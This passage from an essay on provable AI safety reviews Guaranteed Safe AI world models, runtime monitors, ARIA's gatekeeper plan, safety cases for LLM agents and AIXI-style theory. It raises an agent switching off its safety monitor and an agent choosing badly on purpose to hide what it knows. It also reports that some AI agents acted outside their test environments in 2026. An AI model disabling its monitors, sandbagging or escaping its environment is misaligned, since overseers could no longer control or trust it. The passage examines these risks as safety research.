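*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that the model can be incomplete as long as everything it implies is true. The model might imply only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, without giving the exact value or any probabilities. That is enough if the system is safe at every temperature below 50. But as with the sets of probabilities in infra-Bayesianism, the real world still has to stay within what the model allows. If the temperature can reach 60, the proof no longer guarantees that the system is safe.

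Designers can allow for errors in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues suppose that the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. If the proof covers n steps, the real system meets the specification with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37 per cent if ε is one in 1,000, and 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million. The proof does not supply ε, though, and there may be no reliable estimate of it for an unfamiliar situation.

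Another defence is to monitor the system while it runs and switch to a simpler backup if the data differ from the model's predictions. The verifier may then have to look only a couple of steps ahead to check that the backup could still make the system safe. This works well for a robot that can stop moving, but it does not help if the first sign that the model is wrong is the accident itself, as it would be on the bridge.

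#### Restricted domains

These methods are most convincing when people control the surroundings. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* cites aviation, railways and self-driving cars as areas with current or near-future uses. *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), a programme plan from the British research agency ARIA, has a similarly limited aim. It proposes that people and advanced AI systems together build a "gatekeeper" that keeps an AI agent within agreed limits for one application. The programme aims to demonstrate this in at least one narrow domain.

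A narrow domain needs a much smaller model, but something has to keep the agent inside it. Dalrymple and colleagues would add a condition to the specification that the system must never enter situations where the model may be inaccurate. The verifier can prove that the agent meets this condition only if the model correctly describes the edge of the domain and every way across it. Describing these is feasible for a train on a fenced track, but for a program with an internet connection it may be as hard as modelling everything outside the domain.

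#### World models inside capable agents

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, a sufficiently accurate model of the world must be possible. In *General Agents Contain World Models* (2025), Jonathan Richens and colleagues prove that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, which an observer can recover from the agent's choices.

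Suppose someone asks the agent to attempt an action 100 times and aim for one of two results, either at most k successes or more than k. A capable agent picks whichever result is more likely. If it switches when k is about 70, the action's chance of success is about 70 per cent. Repeating this for other actions and situations gives an observer a model of the whole environment.

The theorem assumes a finite, fully observable environment whose laws don't change and which has no traps, meaning that every state can be reached from every other. Without these assumptions, an agent might achieve its usual goals without knowing what would happen in a rare disaster, which is what a safety proof needs to model. Learning the model from the agent's choices also requires that the agent try to achieve the goals people give it, because an agent that wanted to hide something could choose badly on purpose.

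### Where the system ends

Engineers in safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organized, defensible argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular context. Every safety case therefore depends on the boundary between the system and its context.

A list of parts may settle what a safety case for a train covers. The answer is less clear for an agent built on a language model. The same model may only answer questions in one product, while in another it can run programs, save notes for later and start copies of itself. Evidence about the model alone does not cover what it can do with these tools. A safety case that includes the tools must still specify how to treat the other computers the agent contacts and the people who act on its advice.

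Suppose a safety case relies on a monitor that detects 99 per cent of dangerous actions. If the agent tries 100 such actions and cannot affect the monitor, about one will go undetected. If the agent can switch the monitor off, the 99 per cent figure applies only until it does. Several AI agents acted outside their test environments in 2026, and a safety case that assumed they could not do so would not have covered those actions.

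*Embedded Agency as a Lens on LLM Systems* applies the theory of embedded agents, which are part of the world they reason about, to LLM systems. It supports research on guardrails but expresses doubt that anyone can provide strong assurances about a system not designed for formal verification, or that such assurances would come in time even if they were possible.

### Whether proofs about idealized agents are useful

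Cole Wyeth's *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* (2026) defends the study of idealized agents. AIXI openly pursues only its reward, so the theory makes it easy to see why such an agent would be dangerous. In the theory, designers also have about as much access to the agent as they have to real systems. They can obtain predictions from a language model and choose its rewards, but they cannot yet read most of what happens inside it.

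Wyeth hopes to transfer some of the safeguards to practical systems. Training a system only on short-term feedback might make it optimize only for the near future, as BoMAI does. Software that detects unfamiliar situations might partly replace pessimism. Because results about AIXI hold at best approximately for real systems, Wyeth looks for guarantees that still hold despite fairly large errors, and expects this approach to work better for controlling an agent than for giving it exactly the right values.

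One commenter objects that AIXI has whatever goal its designers give it, whereas a real system trained with rewards may end up pursuing a different goal, a problem called inner misalignment. Wyeth replies that something similar can happen to AIXI, because a bad prior can give it a persistent false belief about where its rewards come from. Wyeth also suspects that a system that generalizes well enough to be very capable might also generalize about reward in the intended way, but does not claim to know.

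Wyeth also suggests that objections based on embedded agency may matter less than people expected. AI systems have so far improved themselves mostly by speeding up software engineering, not by rewriting their own code from within. But the monitor that an agent can switch off presents an embedded agency problem even if the agent never changes itself. A proof that assumes a fixed boundary between agent and environment cannot show that the boundary will hold, so a safety case based on the proof needs separate evidence that it will. For BoMAI, engineers could test whether sound or radio signals escape from the room, which is much easier than testing whether an agent's hypotheses include the truth.

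The practical safeguards may sometimes work where the theorems do not apply. An agent that had seen only light lorries might notice that a heavy one was unfamiliar and ask for help, even if none of its hypotheses included a crack. But no theorem guarantees that it would notice, and a lorry with a heavy load can look just like an empty one.
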